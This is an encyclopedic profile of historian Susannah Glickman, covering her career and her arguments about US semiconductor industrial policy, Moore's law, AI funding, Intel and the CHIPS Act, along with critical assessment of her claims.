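# Susannah Glickman: historian of semiconductors and US technology policy

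## Training, academic posts and the link with the AI Now Institute

Susannah Glickman is a historian of science and technology and an assistant professor at Stony Brook University, a public university in New York State. She studies the making of computer chips and the American industries around it known as "tech". Throughout her work, she asks how the state, private industry and shared stories about the future have together produced chips that keep getting better. On her faculty page, *Susannah Glickman*, she describes her current book project as a study of how ideology turns into policy and detailed practice, and how that practice turns back into ideology.

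A chip, or semiconductor, is a small piece of silicon carrying electronic circuits. These circuits consist mostly of transistors, tiny switches that keep track of the ones and zeros all digital systems run on, according to a Tufts Now (2022) article drawing on the historian Chris Miller. In the late 1950s engineers were working with four transistors on one small piece of material, while a large processor today holds many billions. Chips are made in factories called fabs, and the most advanced fabs are in very few places. Miller said that the US military, like everyone else, relies in many cases on Taiwan and South Korea for the chips in its equipment. That dependence is one reason governments take an interest in the chip trade.

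Developers train an AI system by running an enormous number of simple calculations over a large body of data, adjusting the system a little at each step. Every later use of the system requires more calculation. The computing power this takes, usually called compute, comes from chips. In *AI and Tech Industrial Policy* (2024), Glickman calls advances in AI "entirely dependent on computing power". Her example, taken from a 1999 National Research Council report, is speech recognition. Hidden Markov models, a statistical method for guessing which words lie behind a stretch of sound, became practical for continuous speech on personal computers only in the 1990s, once processors and memory had improved enough. The example shows that hardware can hold back a technique, but "entirely" is perhaps a little strong, since somebody also had to devise the method.

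Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, purchases, trade rules, research or planning. The CHIPS Act of 2022, for example, committed about $52 billion to chip manufacturing and research in the United States.

The most important of the "stories about the future" in Glickman's question is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that chips would keep improving at a regular, exponential pace. No law of physics requires this improvement, but if chip firms, their suppliers and government agencies all expect it, they will set budgets and deadlines by it. The spending makes better chips more likely to arrive on time, and their arrival strengthens the expectation of further improvement.

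### From quantum algorithms to chips

Glickman received a BA in anthropology and mathematics from Reed College in Portland, Oregon, in 2015. She had arrived wanting to be a philosopher. In Pugliese's interview *Susannah Glickman* (2026), in November magazine, she recalled that Reed offered only analytic philosophy, which put her off, and that anthropology seemed to allow the same questions to be asked more empirically. She tried a couple of mathematics classes after reading the theorist Manuel DeLanda, and a professor suggested that she major in the subject.

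Reed requires a year-long thesis in each major, so Glickman wrote two. Her anthropology thesis followed metaphors of the body through cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), finance and medicine. For mathematics, she hesitated between factory logistics and quantum algorithms, and chose the second. Her *Curriculum Vitae* gives the topic as optimal queries for the dihedral hidden subgroup problem. Roughly, the problem concerns the rotations and reflections that leave a regular polygon looking the same. A function assigns a value to each of them, and two share a value exactly when they differ by a member of some smaller, unknown group of symmetries. The task is to identify the smaller group by requesting values of the function, making the best use of each request, or query. Quantum computers, which calculate with quantum states instead of ordinary ones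 and zeros, can solve problems of this family with far fewer queries than ordinary computers.

At the time no machine could run such algorithms at a useful scale. Glickman told Pugliese that the anthropologist in her could not see the point of "writing algorithms for computers that don't exist, might never exist". Her supervisor, James Pommersheim, cited precedents such as Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century and worked on a theory of computation without foreseeing today's digital machines. This did not satisfy her. Babbage's case may explain why a person would think about an unbuilt machine, but it does not explain who pays for an entire field to do so for decades. She applied to graduate school with that question.

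From 2013 to 2016, Glickman worked as a research assistant to Aaron Mauck, a lecturer in the history of science at Harvard, on the history of the "biomarker", a measurable sign of the body's condition such as the hormone cortisol. She also continued the quantum research with Pommersheim for a year after graduating.

Glickman entered Columbia University's doctoral programme in history in 2016 and received an MA in 2018, an MPhil in 2019 and a PhD in August 2023. Her advisor was Matthew L. Jones, a historian of science for whom she had also taught on a course about the history of data. The other committee members were Alma Steingart, who works on the history of mathematics, Anders Stephanson (American foreign relations), Richard John (business and communications) and Timothy Mitchell (political theory). The dissertation, *Histories, 'Tech', and a New Central Planning*, began with the question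 of how quantum computing, a field with nothing to sell, had kept its funding when the emphasis was on useful applications. Glickman found that agencies and university programmes were already in place to support speculative technology. When she looked for their origins, she concluded that she had to understand the semiconductor industry, which had organised itself around future products much earlier.

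Glickman's move from quantum computing to chips helps to explain why she gives so much weight to forecasts and promises in her account of the chip industry. It may also bias that account. Quantum computing in the 2010s had many promises and few products, whereas the chip industry had been delivering on its promises for half a century, so a historian who studied quantum computing first could overstate what the two fields have in common.

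At Columbia, Glickman was in American history rather than a department of science studies. She credits the Civil War historians there, above all Stephanie McCurry, with teaching her to look at regions and gender, which training in the history of technology alone might have left out. She calls her time at Columbia "a double education", and the other half was trade union work. From 2018 to 2023 she represented the history department in the student workers' union, which belonged to the United Auto Workers (UAW), and she worked with the UAW during the car workers' strike. At Stony Brook she represents her department in the faculty union and is a delegate to the Long Island branch of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. She told Pugliese that organising had shaped how she thinks about politics, and readers can fairly keep this in mind when she writes about public money going to private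 firms.

### Posts, fellowships and leave

Stony Brook appointed Glickman in 2023. Her courses there have included Cold War Sciences, Technologies of Capitalism and a seminar on how historians write about time.

Glickman held two fellowships at the Science History Institute, a library, museum and research centre in Philadelphia, as she moved from student to professor. She names them as the Cain Fellowship (2022–23) and the Haas Fellowship (2023–24). Science History Institute (2022) lists her among that year's short-term fellows, with a project on "Quantum, 'Tech,' and the New Central Planning." Science History Institute (2023) lists her as a short-term fellow again, this time with Stony Brook as her university and her dissertation's title as her project.

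Some of the funding for her doctoral research came from the industry she was studying. IBM, which makes quantum computers and for decades made its own chips, gave her a history research grant in 2021. In May of that year she gave three short talks at an IBM conference on the physics of computation and discussed the history of quantum information on the company's podcast. The IEEE, the engineers' professional association, funded her through its history programme in 2021–22. She received more than a dozen awards during her Columbia years, mostly from universities and scholarly societies, but these two suggest how much access she had to the people she was writing about.

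Since 2025 she has mostly been on leave. Stony Brook University first listed the leave as ending in autumn 2026, but now lists her as on research leave for 2026–27 as well. In 2025–26 she held a visiting senior research fellowship at the University of Edinburgh, under the SIGMA programme, and a faculty fellowship at Stony Brook's humanities centre. For 2026–27 she has a fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which SBU News announced in *Susannah Glickman Awarded Fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study*. The institute's School of Social Science invites about twenty scholars a year to pursue their own research, and around half of them join a seminar on a common theme. The theme for 2026–27 is "Emerging Forces in Global Political Economy", according to the institute's *School of Social Science*. Glickman told SBU News that the seminar suited the direction of her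 work and that the year would give her time to develop her book, a history of the post-Cold War state as seen through the high-tech and defence industries.

### Archives, interviews and fieldwork

Glickman combines documents with interviews. When she was a student, Columbia University's *Glickman, Susannah* listed her methods as archival and ethnographic. Ethnography, a method from anthropology, means spending time among a group of people to learn how they work and what they take for granted. The Science History Institute's later profile, *Susannah Glickman*, pairs archives with oral history, or interviews with people who took part in the events, though she had been doing interviews since the beginning of her doctorate. She started with the first generation of quantum computing researchers. Charles Bennett of IBM and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced her to others in the field,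 and those contacts led her to people in government, including at the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research.

Glickman interviews participants partly because much of the record of the national security state is closed to the public, and they can sometimes describe what it contains. She told Pugliese that interviews often send her in directions she would not have thought of and give a fuller sense of the world around a document. She does not use them as a substitute for archival work.

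That rule is sound but hard to follow in her field, because interviews are most valuable where the files are secret, and there a historian has the fewest documents to check them against. People in the industry also have their own interests. Glickman told Pugliese that a Ukrainian drone manufacturer had suggested to her that people with a financial stake were behind certain articles about certain drone companies, and she added that she was sure this was happening all over. She may well be right, but the manufacturer sells drones too, so the remark is more a lead for further research than a finding.

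Glickman's background in anthropology also shows in how she treats beliefs. She asks what people do because they believe Moore's law, including which budgets they use it to justify, which plans they draw up and which investors they persuade, whereas an engineer might ask whether it is true and for how much longer. She thinks some scholars of technology are wrong to treat it as a law of nature, and suggests calling it a "social fact", sociologists' term for something that constrains each person because everyone else goes along with it, as money does.

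### The AI Now Institute

The AI Now Institute is an American policy research organisation and a persistent critic of the AI industry. It was founded in 2017 and has been independent since mid-2022. It relies on foundations for funding and accepts no money from corporate donors, including technology companies. In March 2024 it published *AI Nationalism(s)*, a collection on how governments support AI. Glickman wrote the first chapter, a history of American policy towards chips and AI.

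Glickman certainly wrote that chapter, but there is no record of her holding a fellowship at the AI Now Institute. The byline gives her name without a title. An undated page on the institute's website lists her under "Frequent Contributors", a heading that covers both staff and outsiders. Several others on the page also have a title next to their names (Jai Vipra is a research fellow and Leevi Saari the EU policy fellow), but Glickman has none. The three new fellows the institute welcomed in February 2026 were Katie Wells, Aya Ibrahim and Bóxī Wú. Glickman is not among the several fellows on its November 2026 team list.

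Glickman's CV, which dates from autumn 2025, also suggests that she was not an AI Now fellow. It lists the AI Now chapter as both a publication and a presentation, but no AI Now fellowship. An oversight is unlikely, since the CV includes even conference travel grants and fellowships she turned down. Her university page did not mention an AI Now fellowship either as of July 2026. She is therefore accurately described as a contributor to AI Now's publications. This has some bearing on how to read the chapter, since AI Now sets out to change policy towards the industry and its fellows work within that programme, while Glickman wrote as a university historian.

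Glickman publishes mainly for general readers, in the New York Review of Books, the political economy journal Phenomenal World and The American Prospect, a political magazine whose author page for her lists three articles. She has also appeared on Bloomberg's Odd Lots, the Lawfare Podcast and Jacobin Radio, and has spoken at Harvard and Stanford. Of the nine publications she listed in autumn 2025, one was a full research article for an academic journal. It was a study of the politics of exponential growth, which *Social Studies of Science* had accepted but not yet printed.

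## How the US government built the chip industry and AI

In her chapter for the AI Now Institute, Glickman argues that the United States never abandoned industrial policy, though many commentators welcomed the CHIPS Act of 2022 as its return. She traces the Act to a policy that took shape under Ronald Reagan, when officials began to treat the commercial success of chip firms as a matter of national security. She argues that both parties continued this policy while promoting the myth of the lone entrepreneur who needed no help. In The American Prospect's *Chips on the Table* (2025), she adds that the coalition for such measures always depends on what people imagine an enemy nation can do.

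Glickman's evidence comes from letters in the Clinton presidential library, her own interview with the former official Arati Prabhakar, and many books by other historians.

### From Vietnam to a programme for small firms

In the early Cold War, military agencies, above all the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for much of American computing research. That funding shrank as the Vietnam War wound down. The Mansfield Amendment, a short-lived 1969 law, barred the military from funding research without a military application. By 1975 Defense Department funding for mathematics and computer science had reached a two-decade low, and DARPA's director was pressing researchers for quick results. Massachusetts and California suffered most. Raytheon, a Massachusetts contractor, went from 30,000 jobs to 3,500.

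Two groups organised in response. One was engineers and scientists who had lost defence work and wanted to convert the industry to civilian uses. Many of them put their hopes in George McGovern's 1972 presidential campaign. The other was venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, most of which fail, in the hope of large gains from a few. William J. Casey, later Reagan's CIA director, lobbied on their behalf for subsidies and tax benefits for "small innovative businesses". The groups came together in January 1980 at a White House conference on small business, which made the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) its top legislative priority. President Carter cut the programme's funding, and angry members of the coalition moved to the right for that year's election. Reagan then gave them most of what they asked for.

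Under SBIR, federal agencies pay for the first two phases of a young company's development, and private investors invest in the third. By then the government has judged the results of the early technical work, so investors take less risk and wait less time for a return. Glickman concludes that the programme gave venture capital a permanent place in industrial policy.

Glickman makes a good case that high-tech subsidies had gained supporters well beyond the Pentagon, including liberal Democrats from Massachusetts and conservative financiers. It would be harder to argue that SBIR built the chip industry, because civilians were already buying far more chips than the military by the late 1970s, and the big electronics companies opposed Reagan's support for the programme. The established chipmakers looked to Washington for help because of competition from Japan.

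### Japan and SEMATECH

In 1976 the Japanese government brought the country's five largest chipmakers into a joint research programme to make complex chips easier to manufacture. It worked well enough that American firms later copied it. Orders for US chips dropped suddenly in December 1984, and lobbyists for the US industry argued in Washington that its falling market share endangered national security.

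The government responded with a 1984 law that exempted research consortia from some antitrust rules, which allowed competing firms to work together. The law made possible SEMATECH, a research consortium that US chip firms founded in 1987 with about half a billion dollars of federal money. Its members agreed on common specifications, so makers of chip machinery could build to one standard instead of a different one for each customer. Glickman, Kak and Myers West (2026) recount in *The Great AI Grift* that the Reagan administration also threatened sanctions in 1986 to secure a 20 per cent share of the Japanese market. They cite the economists Laura Tyson and David Yoffie, who called the resulting deal the first major US trade agreement motivated by lost high-tech competitiveness rather than lost jobs.

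By 1993 the American chip industry had recovered, and Clinton's officials credited SEMATECH and the opening of the Japanese market. Glickman reports this without much challenge, although those officials wanted to extend the SEMATECH model, which gave them a reason to judge it favorably.

Chris Miller's *Chip War*, which her chapter cites repeatedly, gives more of the credit to companies. Micron, a small firm in Idaho, learned to make memory chips very cheaply. Intel gave up memory for microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, and South Korean firms undercut Japanese ones in the memory market. SEMATECH spent heavily to save GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, but GCA closed in 1993. Anderson, in *Faculty & Staff Media*, also quotes Miller on the fundamental part immigrants have played in the industry since its earliest days.

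The two accounts overlap. Micron, Miller's example of private enterprise, asked Washington in 1985 for duties on Japanese memory chips. Government help probably gave the American firms more time, but it does not explain why Intel used that time so much better than GCA.

### How industrial policy went out of sight

Reagan's support for chip firms angered free-market conservatives, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, had less standing with them. In 1990 Bush's administration removed DARPA's director, Craig Fields, after he approved a $4 million investment in a company making semiconductor devices. Michael Boskin, an economic adviser to Bush, is supposed to have asked what the difference was between potato chips and semiconductor chips, though Glickman notes that he may never have said it. But the government continued to support computing, including through a large supercomputer programme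 that began in 1989.

The Clinton administration wanted to go further and the industry was keen to help. Then the Republicans won Congress in November 1994. Led by Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House (Glickman mistakenly calls him majority leader), they attacked two programmes that supported electronics firms and tried to dismantle the Commerce Department. Industry and agencies blocked most of the changes. Glickman argues that officials nonetheless learned from the attack to conceal what they were doing. They ran what she calls a "shadow policy", spreading the money over so many agencies and budget lines that few people could see the whole. They dispersed AI funding in the same way, through programmes with names such as Intelligent Integration of Information.

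This is the most original claim in the chapter, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the rest. Evidence that money was spread across agencies does not show that officials were hiding it. One of Glickman's own documents, an April 1993 letter between Clinton officials, already describes cooperation in microelectronics as dispersed across agencies and firms. That was a year and a half before Gingrich's victory, and American research funding had long come from many agencies. Showing concealment would require documents in which officials say they renamed or moved a programme to protect it. Such documents may well exist, as Glickman has worked on the question for years and lists a 2021 talk subtitled "How the State Learned to Hide Industrial Policy 1980-2010", but the chapter does not quote any.

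In Glickman's account, the policy decayed after 2000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 protected military budgets, but the second Bush administration let firms largely do as they liked and relaxed export controls at Intel's request. Obama's officials favoured companies that design chips over those that make them. More and more American firms went "fabless", sending their designs to factories abroad, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan. By 2016 defence officials were alarmed about the state of the industry. Shortages during the Covid pandemic then alarmed politicians too, and Congress later passed the CHIPS Act.

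US chip policy has stayed largely the same in its reasoning and its supporters. A chipmaker asking for help in 2021 could have made nearly the same case as one in 1985, with China in place of Japan. The means changed much more. SEMATECH received about half a billion federal dollars for shared research, whereas the CHIPS Act committed about a hundred times as much, before inflation, and much of it went openly to individual companies for their own fabs. Fields lost his job over a $4 million shareholding, but in 2025 the federal government took 10 per cent of Intel. If policymakers neglected chips for fifteen years in between, as Glickman thinks, then those who spoke of a "return" in 2022 were partly right.

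### Moore's law and the roadmap

Moore originally forecast that the most profitable number of components on a chip would double every year, which would multiply it by 1,024 over a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, which lowers the ten-year multiple to 32. Moore's law was therefore open to revision early on, and it looks more like a target than a law.

The historian Cyrus Mody similarly calls Moore's law more a self-fulfilling prophecy than a prediction, and points to the enormous investment of money, people and institutions that it required. Glickman told Pugliese that another historian, Christophe Lécuyer, had shown how Intel used the law to sell its future chips along with its present ones. A customer who believed that Intel's next chip would be far better had a reason to stay, even if a rival's current chip was just as good. She also pointed out that the law is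 nearly always in crisis. Anyone who wants research money can announce that Moore's law is ending, without having to point to a foreign enemy.

The semiconductor roadmap turned this expectation into a plan. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals and testing equipment. These come mostly from different companies and must all be ready at about the same time. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it is two years early and holds up everyone else if it is two years late. From the early 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of the US chipmakers, published a shared schedule of what had to be achieved and by when. SEMATECH and the industry's body for university research reorganised themselves around the schedule, and federal agencies fitted their own programmes to it. In the late 1990s the roadmap became international. Software companies and AI researchers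 could then plan on cheaper computing arriving more or less on time.

Glickman had already described the thinking behind this in *The History of Technoscientific Promises and the Promises of Technoscientific History* (2022), an article for the review of the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology. Her example is quantum computing. The scientists she interviewed spent a surprising amount of time telling histories, and one introduced her to a colleague as the field's "family historian". These histories usually present quantum computing as a repeat of ordinary computing, and she found managers in government and industry who expected it to reach the same milestones in about the same number of years. The histories had come to serve as predictions, which helped to raise money. She thinks people use Moore's law in the same way, including some who do not believe it is a law of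 nature.

The full version of Glickman's argument is not yet in print. Her dissertation, whose third chapter covers Moore's law and the roadmap, became a book manuscript, *Imagined Technologies*, which two university presses were reviewing in autumn 2025. Neither the book nor the journal article "Dots on a Graph" appears to have been published by late November 2026. Her faculty page still describes the book as a current project and does not list the article.

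The timing makes it hard to say how much of the progress coordination caused. Chips had been improving exponentially for more than twenty-five years before the first roadmap, so the roadmap cannot have started the process, though it may have sped it up. In the second half of the 1990s, the interval between generations of chip technology shortened from about three years to two. This fits Glickman's account, but Intel and AMD were also competing fiercely in those years, which could have had the same effect.

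Glickman told Pugliese that Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, had restated Moore's law as a mathematical law after hearing a talk by the physicist Carver Mead, who believed that silicon could keep shrinking forever. This understates Dennard's contribution. In 1974 he and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, k. About k² times as many transistors fit in the same area. Each switches k times faster and uses 1/k² of the power, so the chip as a whole gets no hotter. Smaller transistors were therefore faster and used less power, regardless of what anyone expected. This stopped working in the mid-2000s, because transistors leaked too much current for the voltage to keep falling. Processor speeds levelled off even though the roadmap had about another decade to run and the whole industry still believed in it. Through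 planning, the industry could choose only when to take the steps that physics allowed.

Demand matters too, and its role has become easier to see since the roadmap ended in the mid-2010s. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), growing demand for AI is now driving innovation in chip fabrication, memory and the links between chips. No shared plan like the roadmap guides that work.

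A moderate form of Glickman's view survives all this, in which physics made the improvement possible, customers made it profitable, and the roadmap made it regular enough for other industries to rely on. Even this form has a political consequence, because people can rebuild or neglect the institutions that people built. In May 2026, Becker interviewed Glickman on the podcast *Dreaming Against the Machine* about why people have more power over technology's future than they might think.

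### AI as beneficiary and as justification

Glickman includes AI in the same history. In 1962 DARPA set up an office for information processing that turned AI from a handful of small projects into a large field. Whenever companies lost interest because products seemed too far off, federal money kept work going on speech recognition, language and image processing. Until recently, she writes, the government provided most of the funding for AI research.

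Her fullest example is the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983. Two years earlier, a panel advising the Pentagon had ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defence in the 1990s and identified computing power as the main limit on it. Japan then announced its Fifth Generation project, a plan for computers built around AI. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, visited Japan and became convinced that the Japanese were well behind and on the wrong path, but he told Congress otherwise. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. Congress approved the initiative that December. Close to half of its research money went to industry, and the programme spent about $1 billion over ten years without producing the thinking machines it had promised.

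Some of the work proved useful. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the military used an AI system called DART to plan the movement of troops and supplies, and a former head of the agency reportedly said DART justified everything the agency had ever spent on AI. Better chips also let researchers test neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain and are the forerunners of today's AI.

Glickman concludes from this history that promises about AI have often provided cover for funding more ordinary improvements in chips. The Cooper story is good evidence that officials misled Congress by exaggerating the threat from Japan, but they did not hide the need for faster computers, which the Pentagon's advisers had openly called for. Her present-day example is New York's plan for an AI research consortium, announced in January 2024. The source is a press release from the governor's office, which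 is evidence of enthusiasm for AI but hardly of a hidden purpose. A safer claim is that AI has been a popular reason for buying computing power that many other fields could also use.

A further difficulty is that the chips behind the recent AI boom did not come out of a federal AI programme. Nvidia developed its graphics processors mainly for video games, and researchers found around 2010 that they were also very good at training neural networks. Glickman has a partial answer, since the DARPA office of the 1960s paid for early research in computer graphics. But forty years of private investment and game sales to millions of people came between that research and the chips.

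In March 2024, when several chip firms were dismissing AI as a short-term bubble, Glickman left open whether it would bring "anything like the promised revolution". She predicted that the money going into AI chips would change the industry either way, and that forecast has held up well. Industry speakers quoted in Anthony's *AI semiconductor industry trends* (2026) say chip companies now compete over whole systems more than single chips. The Quantum Space's *Is AI Eating the Semiconductor Industry?* (2026) reports warnings at a November trade fair that AI demand is putting carmakers and other industrial chip buyers at risk.

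By December 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they often finished programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI is now hard to describe as mainly a promise. But revenue may never cover the cost of the data centres, so there could still be a bubble even if the technology works.

Glickman's later statements are more sceptical than the chapter, and some are now out of date. She told Pugliese in December 2025 that people imagine AI will keep improving along the curve of Moore's law, but that such growth is very rare. She is right that it is rare, but the growth in chips that she studies lasted half a century, so we can infer little from its rarity about when such growth in AI will stop. She also said that parts of the industry were already asking the government to bail them out of debts from building data centres.

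In April 2026 Glickman and colleagues wrote that large-scale AI relies more on brute force, in data, energy and capital, than on scientific advance. They called artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, "speculative", and cited a survey in which 76 per cent of AI experts doubted that the current approach would reach it. That survey was already about a year old, a long time in this field. Heavy use of computing power also doesn't show that little science is involved, since by Glickman's own account advances in AI have always depended on better chips.

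Even if AI succeeds, they expect mass job losses, higher energy bills, damage to education and greater isolation, and they think the government will have to pay for much of the repair. They worry about a repeat of the chip industry's history, in which the state backed a few favoured firms, asked little of them in return and allowed Intel to become a monopoly that then stagnated. They do not list the risk that people might lose control of very capable systems, which preoccupies many AI researchers.

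## Intel, the CHIPS Act and the case for a publicly owned chip factory

Glickman first wrote at length about Intel's decline in *Semi-Politics*, a 2023 essay in Phenomenal World. She asks whether the United States can again make its own leading-edge chips, those made with the most advanced process available. The essay appeared less than a year after the CHIPS Act passed, before the government had paid out any of the money. Glickman thought the Act was too small and rested on a misunderstanding, and she proposed that the government run its own chip factory.

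### How Intel fell behind

Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968. IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer in 1981, and Intel grew with the PC. In Glickman's account, Intel's later trouble began with this success. Paolo Gargini, a former Intel executive, told her that the company's success in 1994 reduced the pressure on the government to keep investing. By the early 2000s, the next improvements in chips required huge new spending, and American firms looked abroad for partners.

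Know-how then passed to two foreign companies, one of which was TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, or contract chipmaker. American companies that did not want to pay for new factories relied on Taiwanese foundries. When they found that the foundries lacked the latest technology, they sent engineers to teach it. Equipment suppliers passed on to the foundries what they had learned from other leading customers. Between 2006 and 2008, experienced Taiwanese engineers left Intel for TSMC after Intel closed a research site in California.

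The other company was ASML in the Netherlands. It makes the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows finer patterns. According to Glickman, the technology went to ASML because the US government had stopped funding it, Intel could not pay for it alone, and no one else would invest for long enough. ASML is still the only maker of these machines.

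Intel turned down a contract to make the chip for Apple's iPhone. Samsung made that chip for years before TSMC took over in 2014. Glickman writes that Apple offered the contract around 2006 and that Intel declined because the profit per chip looked too small, but wrongly describes it as a contract for computer chips that went to TSMC instead. Intel began supplying the processors for Apple's computers in 2006. Glickman is right that the lost orders mattered, because chipmakers learn by making chips.

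Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate how much foundries learn from experience, using 17,089 survey responses from foundry customers between 2004 and 2019. In their model, cost is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.364, so each doubling of experience cuts the cost of a chip by about 22 per cent, and five doublings cut it to about 28 per cent of its initial level. A foundry's past output with the same process counts fully as experience, while its output with other processes counts at 18 per cent and foreign foundries' output with the same process at 14 per cent. TSMC gained a great deal of experience from making phone chips, while Intel depended on a PC market that had stopped growing.

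Glickman dates the loss of Intel's lead to 2016, which is slightly early. Intel's next manufacturing process was due that year but did not reach volume production until 2019, and TSMC overtook Intel in the meantime. Intel had tried to pack circuits much more tightly in a single step without EUV machines, and too few of the chips worked. It could have bought the machines, since it had invested billions in ASML, which makes them, in 2012. Glickman gives little attention to this engineering misjudgment.

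Glickman puts more weight on the government's failure to protect Intel in the 2010s as it had protected chipmakers from Japanese competition in the 1980s. But those chipmakers were losing money, whereas Intel earned about $21 billion in each year from 2018 to 2020. She also writes that research budgets dwindled, but Intel's rose from about $8 billion in 2011 to nearly $13 billion in 2016. It is hard to see what a rescue would have paid for. She is more persuasive when she says that politicians saw only the benefits of cheap Taiwanese chips and did not worry about where the most advanced ones were made.

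### Did Congress confuse two problems?

During the pandemic, car and household appliance makers ran short of cheap, ordinary chips made with older processes. Glickman argues that the CHIPS Act came about because members of Congress confused this shortage with Intel's failure to keep up in making the most advanced chips. She blames the confusion partly on Congress's decision to abolish its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, in the Gingrich years.

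Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, agree that ordinary chips were the main problem in 2021. They attribute the shortage to the pandemic, American tariffs, Chinese stockpiling and a winter storm that shut down fabs in Texas. A leading-edge fab in Ohio would not have helped much with any of these causes.

The confusion cannot have produced the Act, though. By March 2020 the industry's trade association had published a study indicating roughly how much money it might want, and senators introduced the first version of the bill that June, months before car plants began to stop production. Congress also reserved $2 billion, only about a twentieth of the manufacturing money, for the older types of chip that had run out, so the people drafting the law knew the difference between older and newer chips. More likely, the shortage won votes for an existing plan.

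### What $39 billion could buy

In 2023 Glickman compared the CHIPS Act's $39 billion in manufacturing incentives with the cost of one chip factory, $4 billion to $20 billion. In 2025 she compared the whole $52 billion with the same cost. Both budget figures are correct. The law provided $52.7 billion in all, including $11 billion for research through the Commerce Department and $2 billion for the Defense Department. That explains why Glickman put research at $11 billion in 2023 and $13 billion in 2025.

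These comparisons make the Act look smaller than it was, because the grants were meant to cover only part of each fab. The law generally limited grants to $3 billion per project, as Bown and Wang note, so $39 billion could support thirteen projects, though it would buy fewer than two fabs outright at $20 billion each. Companies could also claim a 25 per cent tax credit on their investment, on top of the $52.7 billion. The credit had no overall limit, and for a large fab it could be worth more than the grant.

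Glickman left the tax credit out in 2023 but included it in 2025, when she suggested that tax breaks might be the future of chip subsidies. Six months later, Congress raised the credit to 35 per cent.

### Workers, shareholders and land in Ohio

For their 2025 article in The American Prospect, "Chips on the Table", Glickman and Madhumita Dutta, a geographer at Ohio State University who studies labour, interviewed officials running the programme, congressional staff, union organisers and people in Ohio. They conclude that the Biden administration oversold the Act as a break with the past. Companies had to submit plans for child care and for reinvesting profits, but the agreements did not require them to carry out those plans.

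By their count, only one recipient, Akash Systems, had promised union neutrality for its permanent workers, meaning it would not fight a union drive among them. Its award was $18.2 million, less than 0.05 per cent of the manufacturing money. Building unions did win contracts to construct and maintain the plants. Median pay for operators and assemblers, the largest group of production workers, was $18.13 an hour, according to the labour sources they cite.

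Glickman and Dutta also criticise stock buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, usually to the benefit of its shareholders. They report that Intel spent $30.2 billion on buybacks from 2019 to 2023. Intel made all those purchases by early 2021, before the Act passed, so the purchases are not evidence that it diverted subsidies. But they show that Intel gave shareholders money it could have spent on fabs, which counts against Glickman's earlier suggestion that Intel fell behind for lack of public support.

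The reporting on Ohio is the strongest part of the article. In the summer of 2021, representatives of the New Albany Company, a property business owned by the billionaire Les Wexner, began approaching farmers and homeowners east of Columbus. They offered perhaps 50 per cent above the market price if sellers signed nondisclosure agreements. Within six months, two related companies had acquired more than 3,190 acres in one township. Local trustees said nobody had told them what the land was for. Intel announced its plant in January 2022. Amazon and Microsoft later bought 1,700 acres from Wexner's company for $400 million, or about $235,000 an acre.

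Developers often buy land secretly because prices jump once owners hear of a big project, and these sellers received more than the going rate. The paper does not give the company's total costs, so its profit is unknown. It still makes a fair point that a public subsidy raised the value of the land and a private developer collected much of the gain.

They put public support for the plant at $1.5 billion in federal grants and nearly $2.5 billion from state and local government. The federal figure matches the Commerce Department's final award to Intel in November 2024. Ohio's development department valued the state's offer at roughly $2 billion in 2022, so a state and local total of nearly $2.5 billion is plausible once local tax breaks are added.

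Glickman and Dutta wrote that the plant would be running by 2030, five years late. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* reported that Intel plans to finish the first factory in 2030 and start it in 2030 or 2031.

### Did the conditions slow construction?

Many supporters of chip subsidies wanted fewer conditions. In 2023 the journalist Ezra Klein complained of "everything-bagel liberalism", in which the government adds so many worthy goals to a project that it struggles to achieve the main one. Child care, union labour and environmental review all added delays or expense, and American fabs already cost more than Asian ones.

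Intel's Ohio factory is poor evidence for this view. Vugrincic (2026) reports in *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* that Intel adjusts its timetable there to customer demand. TSMC blamed its first delay in Arizona on a shortage of skilled workers. The conditions did not deter applicants either, since nearly 600 companies and other bodies had expressed interest by the end of 2023.

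Environmental review was a more serious worry, and Congress relaxed the requirements in October 2024. The law mainly exempted projects under construction by the end of that year and those with a small federal share of the cost. Glickman and Dutta overstate its reach when they write that every subsidised project became exempt.

TSMC's Arizona plant is the best evidence that the policy worked. The authors acknowledge that its yield, the share of chips that work, was at least as high as in Taiwan. They expect production to move back if subsidies and political pressure end, and cite Intel's factories in Ireland as a precedent. But Intel still makes chips in Ireland and opened a new leading-edge factory there in 2023. Since the article came out, TSMC has also raised its total planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion.

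### China's chips and the feared glut

In 2023 Glickman gave China "little chance of catching up" at the leading edge of chipmaking. Two months later Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. TSMC had been making comparable chips since 2018, so China was still behind, but few people in Washington had expected SMIC to get that far under American export controls. Huawei has since produced several generations of AI chips. According to TechNode, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models.

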